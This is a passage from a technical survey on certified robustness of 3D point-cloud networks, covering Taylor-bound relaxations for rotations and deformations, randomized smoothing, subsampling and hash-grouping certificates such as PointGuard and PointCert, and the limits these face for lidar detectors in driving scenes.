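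For angles from −1° to 1°, |θ| is at most 0.0175 radians and θ² is at most 0.000305. The bracket now stays close to −1, and the error lies between −0.000155 and 0. The rotation changes x′ by 0.035 across the interval, so the band around the straight line is more than 200 times narrower than the box.

The narrow band also captures how points move together. A second point at (1, 1, 0) has the same x′ as the first at every angle, so if a later layer subtracts one x′ from the other, the true result is always 0. Boxes allow any result between −0.035 and 0.035, while the Taylor bounds keep it within 0.000155 of 0.

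The derivation works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives. With several parameters, the line becomes a linear function of all the parameters, and R includes a second-derivative term for every pair of them. When one transformation follows another, the chain rule gives the derivatives.

### Splitting the range

The error grows at least with the square of the interval's half-width, so cutting a wide range into pieces reduces it substantially. To certify rotations of up to 60° either way, 3DCertify uses pieces 2° wide and proves each one separately. The 60 pieces cover the whole range without gaps, so if every proof succeeds, the prediction holds throughout. Narrow pieces also help inside the network, where fewer ReLUs can switch between zero and positive and fewer points could supply each maximum.

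The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes. At 2° per piece, a range of ±60° needs 60 proofs for one axis, 3,600 for two and 216,000 for three. Proofs on 64 points took an average of 76 seconds in the group-size test, so the three-axis range would take about 190 days per object if the proofs ran one after another. The experiments with two and three axes therefore use much smaller ranges.

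| Axes and range | Box per piece | Earlier image method | DeepG3D | Taylor3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, ±20° | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| One, ±60° | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Two, ±5° | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Two, ±10° | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Three, ±2° | 1.1% | 1.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Three, ±5° | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that each method certified on 64-point clouds. The percentages match whole numbers out of 92, so 95.7% means 88 of the 100 sampled objects. The claims in the paper's text are weaker than the results in its table, at ±5° for two axes and ±3° for three. Boxes are tolerable for one axis when the range is split into small pieces. With more axes they fail almost completely, even though the earlier image method divides the range into 15,625 parts.

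Lorenz and colleagues also report that Taylor3D certifies only 8.7% of objects for rotations of ±1.5° about three axes. The 58.7% of objects certified for ±5° are also certified for every rotation within ±1.5°, so the lower figure must have been computed without splitting the range, and splitting accounts for the whole difference.

The three-axis result looks surprisingly good compared with the results of attacks on other networks. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported a success rate above 95% with rotations of at most 2.81°. No sound method could certify more than 5% of objects on a network that fails so often. The PointNet in the table must be much more robust, at least on the certified objects. The attack rate therefore does not limit what can be certified on point-cloud networks in general, and the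 58.7% is likewise weak evidence about a network with other weights.

### DeepG3D and the other deformations

DeepG3D, the other method in the table, extends an image technique called DeepG to point clouds. DeepG samples parameter values and fits linear bounds to the results. These bounds may not hold between the samples, so it then uses optimisation to find how far to shift them so that they hold everywhere. With enough samples and a small enough tolerance, the bounds approach the best possible linear ones. But DeepG3D has to solve an optimisation problem for every coordinate of every point, and with many parameters each problem can take exponential time.

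Lorenz and colleagues compared the two methods on rotation and three deformations. Shearing shifts each point sideways in proportion to its height. Twisting turns each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height, so a 20° twist turns the top and bottom by up to 20° each, in opposite directions. Tapering widens the object towards one end and narrows it towards the other.

| Transformation | Range | Taylor3D | DeepG3D | Speed-up of Taylor3D |
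|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | 0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 3,300 times |
| Shear | 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 3,300 times |
| Taper | 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 500 times |
| Taper | 0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 490 times |
| Twist | 10° | 76.1% | 76.1% | 300 times |
| Twist | 20° | 23.9% | 23.9% | 330 times |
| Twist and z-rotation | 10°, 1° | 57.6% | 60.9% | 190 times |
| Twist and z-rotation | 20°, 1° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 160 times |
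| Twist, taper and z-rotation | 20°, 0.2, 1° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1,000 times |

DeepG3D's extra precision matters only for some compositions, while Taylor3D is about 160 to 3,300 times faster in these rows and takes at most about 65 milliseconds. On driving-sized clouds of 300,000 points, Taylor3D bounded a rotation in 0.1 seconds on one processor thread, while DeepG3D took 25 minutes on sixteen. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that Taylor3D could therefore give instant feedback in real-time applications, but these times cover only computing the bounds on the transformed points. Propagating those bounds through PointNet takes a minute or more for just 64 points, so a faster relaxation hardly shortens the whole proof.

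Shearing turns a coordinate into x + θ₁z, which is linear in the parameter, so the Taylor error is zero and both methods describe the transformed cloud exactly. The certified share still falls from 93.5% to 70.7% when the range grows from 0.02 to 0.03. A better relaxation of the shear can't prevent this drop, since the current one is already exact. Either the prediction really changes for some of these objects or the network verifier is too loose.

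Researchers have continued to develop DeepG for images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each single linear bound with several joined linear pieces. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improves the optimisation and runs it on graphics processors.

3DCertify can also handle part segmentation, in which the network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as a wing or a chair leg. A segmentation PointNet computes one pooled description of the object, copies it to every point and joins it to that point's own features. DeepPoly had no rules for these two steps, so Lorenz and colleagues added them. For rotations of up to 10° about the vertical axis, Taylor3D certified 95.6% of the correctly labelled points on 64-point objects from ShapeNet, another collection of computer-drawn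 shapes. With 1,024 points and a range of ±5°, it certified 95.5%. These percentages are averages over points, so they don't guarantee that any particular object keeps its complete segmentation. An object with 64 correctly labelled points would have about three uncertified ones on average.

### Random rotations and deformations

Smoothing can also be applied to the rotation angle, which avoids the pooling problem. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) rotate the object by a random angle drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, run the base network, and average the class probabilities over many draws.

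Rotating an object by α and then by a random angle ε about the same axis rotates it by α + ε in total. Chu and colleagues call such transformations additive. For the smoothed network, the first rotation only shifts a Gaussian distribution over angles, so the usual radius, R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), applies with σ and R measured in degrees. With σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 38°. The formula does not include the number of points. Shearing and twisting about a fixed axis are also additive.

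Rotations about arbitrary axes are composable but not additive, because two of them always combine into another rotation but their angles don't simply add up. For example, a 10° rotation about the x-axis followed by a 10° rotation about the y-axis gives a rotation of about 14.1° about a third axis. The random rotation and the change therefore combine into a distribution that is hard to analyse. Tapering isn't composable, because two taperings multiply a point's width by (1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z), which contains a z² term that no single tapering produces. Chu and colleagues call tapering indirectly composable.

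For both of these cases, Chu and colleagues put the noise on the point coordinates and cover the range with a grid:

1. They choose many parameter values and transform the cloud with each one.
2. Around each transformed cloud, ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball.
3. They calculate how far any transformed cloud in the range can be from its nearest grid cloud. If this distance is smaller than every ball's radius, the balls cover the whole range.

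A rotation by a small angle θ moves a cloud by at most θ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the points' summed squared distances from the centre. For 64 points in a unit sphere, ‖x‖ can be as large as 8. If the certified balls around the grid clouds have radius 0.1, every rotation must then lie within 0.0125 radians, or 0.7°, of one on the grid. For 1,024 points, this limit shrinks to 0.18°. For general rotations, the number of grid clouds also grows with the cube of the grid's resolution, and each cloud needs 10,000 noisy copies. Smoothing does not depend on the network's layers, but for these transformations it must still cover a large parameter space.

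The table compares the certified accuracy of TPC and 3DCertify on 64-point clouds.

| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about z | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation about three axes | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
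| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Taper | 0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and z-rotation | 20°, 0.2, 1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

3DCertify's guarantees are deterministic, while TPC's apply to the smoothed network and hold with 99.9% confidence for each object. Chu and colleagues trained their base networks on transformed objects and rewarded consistent answers, so the table partly compares training methods.

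Some of the gaps are also unreliable. Chu and colleagues calculated 81.0% for 3DCertify by multiplying its 95.7% by an overall accuracy of about 85%. But 92 of the 100 sampled objects were classified correctly, which would give 88% and put 3DCertify ahead for rotations of up to 60° about the vertical axis. The 20.3% for twisting apparently comes from a single unsplit range, although twisting has only one parameter and splitting its range would take little compute. The lead over 3DCertify on three-axis rotations is more convincing, because 3DCertify split those ranges.

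The certificate for ±180° about the vertical axis covers every heading. TPC computes it from 1,000 random turns of the object. Even if all of them give class A, the lower confidence bound on pA is 0.993, which limits the certified angle to about 2.46σ. Certifying 180° therefore requires a σ of at least 73°, so the random turns spread the object over most headings whichever way it first pointed. The smoothed network is robust largely because it averages over these headings. This works only if the base network recognises the object at most headings, which training on rotated objects encourages.

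TPC's certified accuracy rises with more points, while 3DCertify's falls. For rotations of up to 3° about the vertical axis, TPC reaches 90.5% at 1,024 points, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify. This is because PointNet becomes more accurate with more points and smoothing doesn't require a bound on the max pool. *3DeformRS* (2022), another smoothing method for deformations, shows the same pattern against 3DCertify. TPC also works with more elaborate networks. Replacing PointNet with CurveNet, a newer design, raised TPC's certified accuracy for twists of up to 180° from 64.3% to 86.2%. For part segmentation with rotations of up to 10°, TPC certified 86.1% of all points, compared with 84.8% for 3DCertify.

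### Networks that ignore rotation

Neither 3DCertify nor TPC was tested on translation, because PointNet's usual preprocessing centres every object, which removes any shift. Preprocessing can also remove rotation. One method finds the cloud's main axes by principal component analysis and aligns them with the coordinate axes. Each axis can point either way, so several alignments are possible, and the network processes all of them and averages the scores. Other designs compute only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances and angles between points. If a network is exactly invariant, its construction proves that the prediction holds at every angle.

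Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use this invariance to certify clouds that have been rotated and also had their points displaced. They first prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves it. If the noise has the same σ in every direction, rotating it doesn't change its distribution, so a rotation-invariant base network gives a rotation-invariant smoothed network. Ordinary smoothing then certifies all clouds within a distance r of the original cloud X. Any cloud X′ that can be rotated into that ball must receive the same prediction, which gives the certified set

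**all X′ for which some rotation brings X′ within distance r of X.**

To check a particular X′, one uses a closed formula to compute the rotation that best aligns it with X, then measures the remaining distance.

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on ModelNet40 with σ = 0.1. They moved the points by a total Euclidean distance of 0.1, rotated the result by up to 10° and measured how often the certificate covered the outcome. With ordinary smoothing, that rate dropped to almost zero at 2°, while with the invariance-aware version it stayed nearly constant at all angles. Ordinary smoothing fails here because r can't exceed about 0.32 with 10,000 samples, and a 2° turn typically moves a ModelNet40 cloud by more than 0.5.

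They also derived the strongest certificate provable from the invariance and the class probabilities alone. For translation, it is identical to the simple one above. For rotation, it is strictly stronger in theory, and in one case where the clouds were tiny compared with the noise, it nearly doubled the certified distance. But ModelNet40 clouds are large compared with any noise that leaves the network accurate, and in the rotation test the stronger certificate covered no additional samples.

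Rotation-invariant networks can be more sensitive to noise, however. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) measured how much a network's internal description of an object drifts as a disturbance goes from mild to severe, where 0 means no drift. For rotation about the vertical axis on ten ModelNet40 categories, PointNet drifted by 0.259 and the rotation-invariant RIConv by −0.0003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For random noise on the points, PointNet drifted by 0.143 and RIConv by 0.447. Rotation-invariant designs like RIConv depend on local reference axes, which noise can tilt. These measurements are not proofs, but they suggest that an invariant network may be harder to certify against point displacement. Training can reduce this disadvantage. After Chowdhury and colleagues trained every network to give similar descriptions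 of clean and disturbed objects, the best invariant network and the best ordinary one had the same average accuracy, 82.3%, on a separate set of corrupted objects.

### A car that turns in front of a lidar

All the methods above rotate a fixed list of points. A lidar doesn't record such a rotation when a real car turns.

Suppose a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide stands 20 m ahead of the sensor, facing directly away from it. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2° apart, they land about 7 cm from each other, and one horizontal row of pulses produces about 26 points on the rear of the car and none on the sides. If the car then turns by 30°, the rear appears only 1.56 m wide from the sensor, and one side comes into view with an apparent width of 2.25 m. The same row now produces about 21 points on the rear and 28 on the side, most of which is further away.

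Rotating the old scan by 30° would give 26 points on the rear of the car and none on the side. The new scan has about 49 points, and more than half of them lie on the side, which the lidar couldn't see before. Even the points on the rear fall in different places, because the pulses keep their directions while the car turns. No rotation angle θ turns the old scan into the new one, so a rotation certificate for the old scan doesn't cover the new scan, however large the certified range. A turn of only 3° brings the side of the car into view. Chu and colleagues state in their definition that the transformations they certify never change the number of points.

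An exactly invariant network has the same problem, because it gives the same answer for the old scan at every angle, but the new scan has a different shape. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this kind of change separately from rotation by removing the points that would be hidden from a random viewpoint. The invariant networks had no consistent advantage in this test. The test selects points from a complete object rather than simulating new pulses, so it is milder than a real rescan.

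A rotation certificate applies when the same measured points all turn together. *Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis (2024)* lists equipment offset and measurement errors among the causes of small rotations. If the lidar's heading is recorded wrongly by 1°, the software rotates every point of every scan by 1° about the sensor. Each car in the scan then turns 1° about its own centre and also shifts. A classifier that centres its input removes the shift, so a certificate for ±1° covers the whole error. A detector that processes the whole scene keeps the shift, which grows with distance from the sensor, and would need a separate proof for it.

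Turning the sensor itself is nearly as harmless, because it still views the scene from the same place. The same surfaces stay visible, and only where the pulses land changes slightly. Moving the sensor sideways, however, exposes new surfaces, just as a turning car does. Chu and colleagues motivate their work with attackers who change a sensor's position or orientation, but their rotation certificates apply only to changes in orientation.

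To certify a turning car, S(x) would have to contain the scan that the lidar would record at each angle. Computing those scans requires a model of the car's full surface, which the original scan doesn't provide. Points also appear, vanish and jump from one surface to another as the angle changes, so the scan has no continuous second derivatives and Taylor3D's error bound no longer holds. A tiny turn can also change the scan by a large distance, which causes a similar problem for TPC's grid argument. COMMIT therefore uses scans from a driving simulator, which generates a new point cloud for each position of the car.

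## When points are added, removed or replaced

When a car turns in front of a lidar, some points disappear from the scan and others appear. Rain, passing objects and laser attacks have similar effects. The main guarantees against such changes count how many points differ, using the distance introduced earlier,

**d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|.**

If P′ is formed by removing a points from P and adding b new ones, then |P ∩ P′| = |P| − a and |P′| = |P| − a + b, so d(P, P′) is the larger of a and b. For example, removing five points and adding three gives a distance of 5.

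A tiny displacement can be a large change on this measure. Shifting all 1,000 points of a cloud by a millimetre leaves none of them in its original position, so d is 1,000. Adding one point gives a d of only 1, but a displacement certificate can't cover it because the new point has no original position to measure from.

In *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) studied whether pooling functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They proved that, for clouds of equal size, max pooling is Lipschitz continuous with respect to the total distance the points have to move to turn one cloud into the other. If the sizes can differ, it is Lipschitz continuous under only one of the three distances they studied, the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest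 distance from any point of either cloud to the nearest point of the other. An added point on the object's surface hardly affects this distance, but a remote one can make it arbitrarily large. In an experiment, adding a single, very remote point to every ModelNet40 test cloud reduced accuracy by 20.1 percentage points for a network with max pooling and by 2.0 for one with mean pooling.

### What max pooling guarantees by itself

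PointNet's structure alone guarantees that at most K points determine its output, because each of its K pooled features takes its value from one point. Qi and colleagues call these the critical points and proved that deleting any of the others leaves the output unchanged. Adding a point also has no effect, as long as none of its features exceeds the current maximum. Their theorem covers the network without T-Nets, because T-Nets have their own max pools, which add further critical points.

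Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, found that critical points make up about 25% of a cloud on average. Deleting the other 75% of such a cloud would leave the output unchanged. But an attacker would target the critical points, so a guarantee against any r deletions needs a different argument.

Suppose a feature has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on four points.

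| Points deleted | Lowest possible maximum | Highest possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Deleting r points lowers a feature's maximum the most when it removes the r largest values, leaving the (r + 1)-th largest as the new maximum. Deletion can never raise the maximum. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) published this bound for graph networks in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. In these networks, a node may take a maximum over its neighbours, and deleting an edge removes one neighbour. PointNet's global max pool works like a single node with every point as a neighbour.

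Their rule also covers points that move, using the (r + 1)-th largest lower bound instead of the (r + 1)-th largest exact value. In the four-point PointNet used to introduce bound propagation, the lower bounds for ε = 0.1 were 2.7, 1.2, 0.7 and 0, so after one deletion the pooled feature is still at least 1.2. Bound propagation can carry such intervals through the rest of the network as usual.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska prove that the bound is exact for each feature. It is not exact for all features together, because one point rarely has the largest value in every feature. Take three points with the feature pairs (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), and a network that outputs "vehicle" if m₁ + m₂ − 1 is positive, where m₁ and m₂ are the pooled values. Deleting any one point lowers at most one maximum to 0.2, so the score stays at 0.1 or higher. Bounding each feature separately allows both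 maxima to fall to 0.2, which gives a score of −0.6, so the prediction can't be certified. With 1,024 features, the combined bound can be very loose.

For a single deletion, you can avoid the loss by deleting each critical point separately and rerunning the network each time. A cloud of 1,024 points with 256 critical ones needs 256 runs for one deletion, but roughly nine billion for five. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska instead use a constraint solver for their graph networks. It gives exact answers, but it slowed down on networks that take maxima once the budget reached five edges. They tested it on citation, fraud and biochemical data, where a node typically has far fewer neighbours than a lidar scan has points.

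Additions are harder. A new point can't lower a feature's maximum, so each feature's lower bound stays the same, but its upper bound rises to the largest value the feature can take anywhere a new point might lie. A verifier then has to bound PointNet's first layers over that whole space instead of over a small cube around each point.

### PointGuard

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) draws k points at random from the cloud, classifies that subset with the base network, repeats this many times and outputs the most common class. It does not analyse the network's layers. If k is small, a few changed points will be missing from most subsets, so the votes from those subsets stay the same.

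Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k points out of n. The share of subsets that avoid r particular points is

**q(r) = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).**

Let pA be a lower bound on the share of subsets that give the predicted class A, and pB an upper bound on the share for any other class. If an attacker replaces r points, a share 1 − q(r) of the subsets contains a replaced point. At worst, all of these subsets switch from A to the runner-up. Deletion removes the affected subsets without creating new ones, so A can lose subsets but no other class can gain any. Addition keeps all the old subsets but creates new ones, which may all give a class other than A.

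The last column gives the largest certified r for a cloud of 2,048 points with k = 16, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

| Change | Certified if | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 − q(r) < (pA − pB)/2 | 64 |
| Addition | C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 < pA − pB | 76 |
| Deletion | 1 − q(r) < pA − pB | 195 |

Liu, Jia and Gong prove that nobody can certify a larger number from these probabilities alone. As with Gaussian smoothing, a particular base network may still tolerate more.

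There are too many subsets to classify them all, so PointGuard estimates pA and pB from 10,000 random ones. The confidence level is 99.99% per cloud for all class probabilities together, and PointGuard abstains if it can't show that pA exceeds pB. On ModelNet40, even if all 10,000 subsets receive the same label, PointGuard can only conclude that pA is at least 0.9987. This limits any certificate to 86 replacements out of 2,048 points, about 4%. The limit is roughly 0.69·n/k, so a smaller k allows more changes but gives the base network fewer points from which to recognise the object.

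With PointNet as the base network and k = 16, PointGuard's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 69.7% for 30 replaced points. An attack that replaced 30 points reduced the accuracy of an ordinary PointNet to 0%. Gaussian smoothing certified nothing, because a replaced point can move between opposite corners of the cube that contains the objects, a distance of about 3.46, while the certified radius can't go much above 1.5 with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples.

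For deletions, Liu, Jia and Gong compared PointGuard with DUP-Net, a defence that discards outlying points and offers no proof.

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's accuracy is only three or four percentage points below DUP-Net's here, and it is guaranteed. DUP-Net's figures come from one attack, and a stronger attack could lower them. Liu, Jia and Gong suspect that existing deletion attacks are weak, because an undefended network sometimes kept a higher accuracy under attack than PointGuard could certify.

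The PointGuard paper also tests the method on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans made with a depth camera. The 2,061 test objects, cut from these scans, fall into 16 categories and again have 2,048 points each. The base network is DGCNN, a graph-based classifier. The results appear only as curves, which show the same pattern. PointGuard's accuracy starts slightly below that of the undefended network, whose accuracy quickly drops to zero when an attacker adds or replaces points.

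On both datasets, the base network was trained on random subsets of each point cloud. Complete clouds have about a hundred times as many points per object as the network later receives, and training on them gave much lower certified accuracy.

### PointCert

Zhang and colleagues replaced the random subsets with fixed, disjoint groups, which makes the guarantee deterministic. PointCert works as follows:

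1. It writes each point's coordinates as a string and applies a hash function, which turns the string into a large, seemingly random integer. The remainder after dividing this integer by m is the number of the point's group.
2. The base network classifies each group that isn't empty.
3. The class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one earlier in a fixed list wins.

Adding or deleting a point affects only that point's group, so it can change only one vote. Replacing a point can change two votes, because the old and new points may belong to different groups. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, since the winner may lose a vote that the runner-up gains.

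Suppose 100 groups give 60 votes to "car", 30 to "bus" and 10 to other classes. After 15 additions or deletions, the count could be 45 to 45. If "car" comes before "bus" in the list, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers 15 changes. Otherwise the certificate covers 14 changes, after which "car" still leads by at least 46 to 44. Seven replacements also affect at most 14 groups, so the certificate covers seven whichever class is listed first. An eighth could make the count 44 to 46.

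The general formula is

**t = ⌊(M_A − M_B − s) / (2τ)⌋,**

where M_A is the number of votes for the winner, M_B is the number for a rival, s is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and τ is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for replacements or mixtures. One uses the rival that gives the smallest t. The brackets mean rounding down.

Disjoint groups are essential for a deterministic guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also made PointGuard deterministic by fixing its random numbers in advance. A single added point could then affect every subset in the worst case, and the certified accuracy was low.

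Hashing the coordinates has a drawback when the sensor moves. If a point shifts by a millimetre, its string changes and the hash function assigns it to an unrelated group. Consecutive sweeps of the same street have hardly any points with identical coordinates, so a certificate for one doesn't cover the next.

Zhang and colleagues consider three scenarios in which a company trains the base network and a customer uses it with PointCert. In Scenario I, the company trains the network on complete clouds, and the customer applies it directly to the groups. In Scenario II, the company trains it on groups. In Scenario III, the company trains it on complete clouds, and the customer adds a completion network that reconstructs the whole object from each group before classification. Scenario II gave the best certified accuracy, followed by Scenario III. Scenario I came last because the network had not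 been trained on such sparse input.

PointCert divided each 10,000-point ModelNet40 cloud into 400 groups, so a typical group had 25 points. With PointNet trained on groups, it reached a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker could add, delete and replace up to 50 points in any combination. PointGuard reached 0%. PointCert took less than 0.51 seconds to classify a cloud. It was also tested on ScanObjectNN, which contains real indoor scans of objects in 15 categories.

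The 0% for PointGuard follows from the choice of k. To give both methods similar accuracy on unchanged clouds, Zhang and colleagues set k to 256. At that setting, about 73% of the subsets contain at least one of 50 replaced points, so even a unanimous vote could not give a certificate. With k = 256, PointGuard could certify at most 26 replacements.

PointCert is the better choice for up to about 50 changes, but PointGuard with smaller subsets may be better for larger numbers. A random set of 16 points looks much the same whether it comes from 2,048 or 10,000 points on the same surface, so PointGuard's certified accuracy of 69.7% at 30 replacements out of 2,048 should carry over to about 146 out of 10,000. With 400 groups, PointCert can't certify more than 100 replacements even if all the groups agree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PointGuard tolerates more changes with a very small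 k, but they found its accuracy on unchanged clouds much lower than PointCert's.

### A pedestrian with 20 points

All these objects have thousands of points. If a lidar's pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 87 points at 20 m, 20 points at 42 m and 5 points at 80 m. A budget of 20 points is therefore less than a quarter of the pedestrian's points at 20 m, but more than all of them at 80 m.

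If a pedestrian returns 20 points, deleting up to 20 points can remove every measurement of the pedestrian. A gap in the background may remain, but gaps also occur where pulses hit nothing within range. A detector certified against up to 20 deletions would have to report the pedestrian from the gap alone.

For replacements, the limit is strict. An attacker could replace the pedestrian's 20 points with those the same pulses would have measured on the road or wall behind the pedestrian, producing exactly the scan of an empty street. A detector certified against 20 replacements would have to report a pedestrian in that scan, which would be a false alarm.

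The limit is lower still if the detector should also resist false pedestrians. A scan with ten points from the pedestrian and ten from the background is ten replacements away from both the original scan and the empty street. A certificate against ten replacements for the original scan would require the detector to report a pedestrian in this mixed scan, while the same certificate for the empty street would require it not to. Therefore, at most nine replacements can be certified for both, with any network and any method of proof.

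PointGuard can certify far fewer than nine replacements. With k = 16, each subset contains 16 of the 20 points and has an 80% chance of including any particular point, so PointGuard can't certify even one replacement. With k = 4, it could certify two if the base network recognised a pedestrian from almost any four of the points.

### Occlusion, rain and injected points

The right budget depends on what changes the scan. A budget that counts arbitrary point changes suits an attacker who chooses each point, but it overstates most natural disturbances.

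A lamp post or another pedestrian hides a connected part of an object rather than scattered points, so there are far fewer cases to check. At the pulse spacing above, the rear of a car 20 m away has about 26 points in a horizontal row, and an upright object in front can hide 351 unbroken strips of them. Running the detector on all 351 resulting scans would give an exact certificate for those cases, without any voting. Those scans would still lack the points on the occluding object itself, which replace the hidden ones in a real scan.

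Rain weakens some returns until the sensor misses them, and drops in the air add stray points. A scan of 100,000 points that loses 1% is missing 1,000 points, far more than any certificate described so far can cover. A worst-case budget for the whole scan would also include rain removing every point on one pedestrian. A separate budget for each object is more sensible. If each of a pedestrian's 20 points disappears independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of losing more than five is about 1%. A certificate against any five deletions would therefore cover about 99% of such scans, although real losses are not fully independent because they also depend on distance and surface.

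Attackers who fire laser pulses at the sensor can add only as many points as their equipment allows. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) cites an attack in which 20 added points were enough to make a detector report a car that didn't exist. Injected points can also replace real ones. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) point out that lidars by default record a single return in each direction. If an attacker's signal appears to come from behind a car, the false point replaces the real one on the car. Injecting r signals this way amounts to r replacements, and PointCert tolerates only about half as many replacements as additions.

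Recent attack studies suggest that detectors, too, need separate budgets for added and deleted points. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates both attacks on driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, with attack sizes based on what current hardware can do. Detectors that scored better on clean data were more robust to removed points but often more vulnerable to injected ones. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors that group points into vertical columns are susceptible to injected points. It also found that detection on the nuScenes dataset, which uses a 32-beam lidar, was fragile when points were missing.

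### From single objects to whole scenes

No published certificate appears to cover a stated number of added or deleted points for a lidar detector that processes full scenes. PointGuard, PointCert and FreqCert (*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*) all start with a single object that has already been cut out, and FreqCert covers only displaced points. MMCert extends random subsampling to systems with several inputs.

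Voting over groups fails in a full scene because most groups contain no points from a small object. If PointCert divided a scan of 100,000 points into 400 groups, a pedestrian's 20 points would fall into at most 20 of them. At least 380 groups would contain none of these points, so the majority vote would miss the pedestrian. Giving each group about five of the 20 points would mean using only four groups. Even if the network found the pedestrian in all four, the certificate would cover at most two added or deleted points, or one replaced point.

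PointGuard has the same problem. To keep five of the pedestrian's 20 points on average, each subset must contain a quarter of the whole scan. A subset then has a 56% chance of avoiding two replaced points and a 42% chance of avoiding three. Since a replacement certificate requires a chance above 50%, it can cover at most two replaced points. For a nearby car with 400 points, of which the detector needs about 20, each subset can leave out 95% of the scan, and the maximum rises to 13.

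These numbers include changes anywhere in the scan, because any point in a subset might influence any detection. If a detector classified each fixed patch of ground separately, using only the points inside it, only changes in that patch would count toward the patch's limit. An attacker with 20 points could still concentrate them on one pedestrian, but changes caused by rain on the far side of the street would no longer count. The patches would have to be fixed in advance, because if the detector chose them from the points, as detectors that first propose regions do, an added point could move a patch and change all of its votes at once.

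Voting is more complicated for a detector than for a classifier because a detector also outputs boxes. Different subsets of a car's points give slightly different boxes, so the system has to group the boxes by car before it can count votes. A proof would have to cover this grouping step as well, because a changed point could shift one box enough to put it in another car's group. Even a 90% vote for "car" doesn't limit where the box ends up, and a planner needs both the class and the position to brake in time.

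## Networks that group points into voxels or neighbourhoods

Bound propagation does not need votes, so the small number of points on a pedestrian would not rule it out. But the proofs for PointNet rely on continuity, which lidar detectors lack. PointNet applies the same continuous layers to a point wherever it lies, so a tiny displacement changes every feature only slightly. Lidar detectors for driving first group points by their coordinates, so a tiny displacement can move a point into another group, where the network combines it with different neighbours.

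Recent detectors still begin by grouping points, even though some of the newest designs that *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes use a transformer for the last stage.

### The first stage of PointPillars and SECOND

For detecting cars, Lang and colleagues cover an area of 70.4 m by 80 m with their 0.16 m columns, called pillars. That makes 440 × 500, or 220,000 pillars, of which 6,000 to 9,000 contain points in a typical scan from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. PointPillars processes them in five steps:

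1. The x and y coordinates of each point determine its pillar.
2. The points go into an array with limited room for pillars and for points in each. Zeros fill unused places, and random sampling removes any excess.
3. Each point receives nine numbers. These are its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset from the mean of the pillar's points in three directions, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre in two.
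4. A linear layer, a normalisation and a ReLU turn the nine numbers into 64 features, and the network keeps the largest value of each feature within the pillar.
5. The network writes the 64 maxima to the pillar's position in the pseudo-image. Empty pillars contain zeros.

Step 1 makes the network difficult to bound. If every point stayed in its pillar, steps 3 to 5 would be easier to bound than PointNet, because the offsets are linear functions of the coordinates and each maximum is over at most 100 points.

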